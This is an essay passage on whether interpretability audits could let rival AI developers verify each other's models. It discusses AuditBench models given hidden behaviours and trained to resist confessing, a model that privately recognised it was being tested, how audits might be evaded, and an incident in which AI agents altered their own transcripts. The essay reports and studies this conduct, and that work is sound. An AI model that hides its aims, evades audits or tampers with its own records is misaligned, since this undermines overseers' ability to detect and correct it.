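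This difference can determine whether A hurries. Suppose A cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, as in Karnofsky's scenario, and believes that any misaligned model would cause one. A's unfinished model carries a 5% risk. More safety work would remove that risk, but B has an even chance of releasing first in the meantime. Before the audit, waiting carries a 10% risk (half of 20%), so A releases now. If B's model passes the weaker audit, the risk of waiting is still about 8%, and A releases anyway. If it passes the better audit, the risk is only 2.6%, so A finishes its safety work.

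If B's model fails the better audit and B might release it anyway, waiting carries a 33% risk, and A has even more reason to hurry. The two companies would therefore need to agree before the audit not to release a model that fails it.

A very suspicious rival also needs a much better audit. If A initially sees a 50% chance of misalignment, a pass on the better audit lowers that to 18%. Waiting then carries a 9% risk, so A releases now. Governments that expect the worst of each other may be in this position.

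### What the tools can do now

Nobody knows what share of misaligned models a real audit would catch. The closest thing to a measurement comes from models that researchers have deliberately given hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) introduced 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Most of the models rarely disclosed it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

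The best tool used another AI model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. It needed no access to the investigated model's internals. Tools that examined or altered those internals did worse. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only if those models had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the agent's success to 22.3%.

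These figures can't be used directly in the audit calculation. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had something to find, so the test didn't show how often the tools would raise a false alarm about a sound model. But if questioning a model works better than examining its weights, inspectors could learn a lot without the access that developers are least willing to give. However, success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models, so a developer with something to hide could choose the training that made it hardest to find.

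Newer tools may narrow the gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to put a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into words. One copy of the model learns to describe the activations, and another learns to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description has probably captured much of the information in the activations.

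Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An inspector would want to know this, because a model that recognises an inspection might behave differently afterwards. Agents with the method also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods.

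In the past two years, the leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving particular safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully.

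Anthropic made the change partly out of urgency. Investigators often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, inspectors will need interpretability tools more than *AuditBench* suggests they do.

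Other researchers became more hopeful in 2026 because a basic obstacle began to look smaller. A neuron is a small unit in a model that responds to certain patterns and affects what the model does next. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one by one because many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often trained a second model to break the neurons' activity down into cleaner parts, and studied those instead.

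In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this detour was mostly unnecessary. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counted the two directions separately. In one open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

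In November, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promoted the name "John" for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

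Readable neurons could be especially useful to rivals because each side could examine them with its own tools, without having to trust whoever trained a second model to interpret the first. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in open-weight models that had been given additional training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose.

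A model with readable neurons may still be too large to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model could do nearly as well with only a small share of its neurons active at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Inspectors of frontier models would presumably need AI systems to do most of the reading, and rival developers would then have to agree on which ones to trust.

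Outsiders also don't know whether these methods work on the models that matter most in a race. The leading companies keep their models' designs private (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not show what the model as a whole will do. A neuron that responds to guns might help a model plan an attack, or recognise one and refuse to help.

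### Would it work between real rivals?

Shah doubted that an audit would change the outcome. If the model is safe, the developer could have skipped the audit. If the model is dangerous, the developer won't release it, but someone less careful will release a similar one. The audit helps only if people were uncertain about the danger, the tools find evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time makes a difference. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Shah therefore preferred to use interpretability during training, to keep models from becoming deceptive.

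Shah's later point about reassurance partly answers this objection. An audit of a sound model is still useful if a rival had feared that the model was dangerous. In the example above, B's model was probably sound all along, but A needed the audit to find that out. When a model fails an audit, rivals can also learn something about their own models. If one company showed that a common training method kept producing deceptive models, other companies using it would have a selfish reason to stop.

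Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who criticised nearly every item on Nanda's list in 2023, thought governance work and persuading experts were more direct ways to get rivals to cooperate. Many AI researchers and company leaders signed a public statement on extinction risk that year, and Segerie expected that it had done more for coordination than interpretability ever would. Segerie also doubted that anyone would need interpretability to show that a model was deceptive, because ordinary prompting would probably reveal it sooner. The results in *AuditBench* fit that view fairly well.

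Segerie's argument is strong for the early stages of cooperation, when governments and companies have yet to agree that there is a problem. But a public statement mainly shows what its signatories believe, or want others to think they believe. The signatories of the 2023 statement kept racing, and a rival checking whether they are keeping a later agreement will need evidence about their systems. Interpretability could provide some of that evidence, though it would be a poor substitute for the agreement.

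The tools might also give false reassurance. A capable misaligned model might learn to evade detection, and developers who trained models to pass a particular test might accidentally make this more likely. A false pass could be worse than no audit, because A would slow down for a rival whose model was dangerous.

### What developers would have to reveal

The weights are a company's most valuable secret. Anyone who copies them can run the model and train away its safeguards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method requires more than inspecting the weights, because it involves training two further copies of the model. An outside inspector would need the developer either to hand over the model or to provide computers and let the inspector work on its premises.

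Inspecting the model on the developer's premises seems more realistic. The inspector could bring tools that both sides had examined, run them on the developer's machines, and take away only a result. The two sides would still disagree about how much to disclose about the tools, because a developer that knows exactly how they work can train its model to pass, while one that doesn't may suspect that they copy its secrets. They could partly solve this by agreeing on a large set of tests and choosing some at random on the day of the inspection.

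Inspection also cannot cover models that a developer never shows anyone. Even when a company invites outsiders in, their access can be incomplete. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its Hugging Face incident, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had written. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI told them was also unavailable to its own researchers.

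The agents had looked into altering their own transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence from the model's internals would have been useful in such a case, but Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined them. A rival that wanted to hide a model would offer inspectors far less than OpenAI did. Only other kinds of verification, such as keeping track of AI chips, could give inspectors reason to suspect that the model existed.

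### Could it make the race worse?

Researchers who understand a model better can often improve it. Segerie noted that work on how language models copy patterns from earlier in a text had helped researchers design better models, and that a method for reading a model's intermediate guesses closely resembled one for making models run faster. Segerie feared that publishing interpretability research would be too dangerous once it became really useful. Critch expected companies to use interpretability to develop products faster, and warned that commercial or military work might come to dominate the field.

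If interpretability speeds up every developer equally, it shortens the time they have to reach an agreement, but if only one developer has it, that developer may pull ahead. A tool that makes AI safer can also encourage developers to take more risks, as in the risk-compensation models above. How serious these problems are probably depends on the kind of research. A test that gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer about deception is less useful to engineers than a detailed account of how a model reasons. Rivals who want to cooperate could share the test and keep the detailed account private, although the same research may produce both.

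Rivals might also learn from an inspection how close the race is, which can make them more reckless when a small lead would decide it. An inspector who examines a model's aims can hardly avoid learning how capable it is. Even if the inspector reports only whether the model passed, the date of the inspection may reveal that a new model is ready. Two developers could have their models inspected on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had anything new, so that the date would not reveal this.
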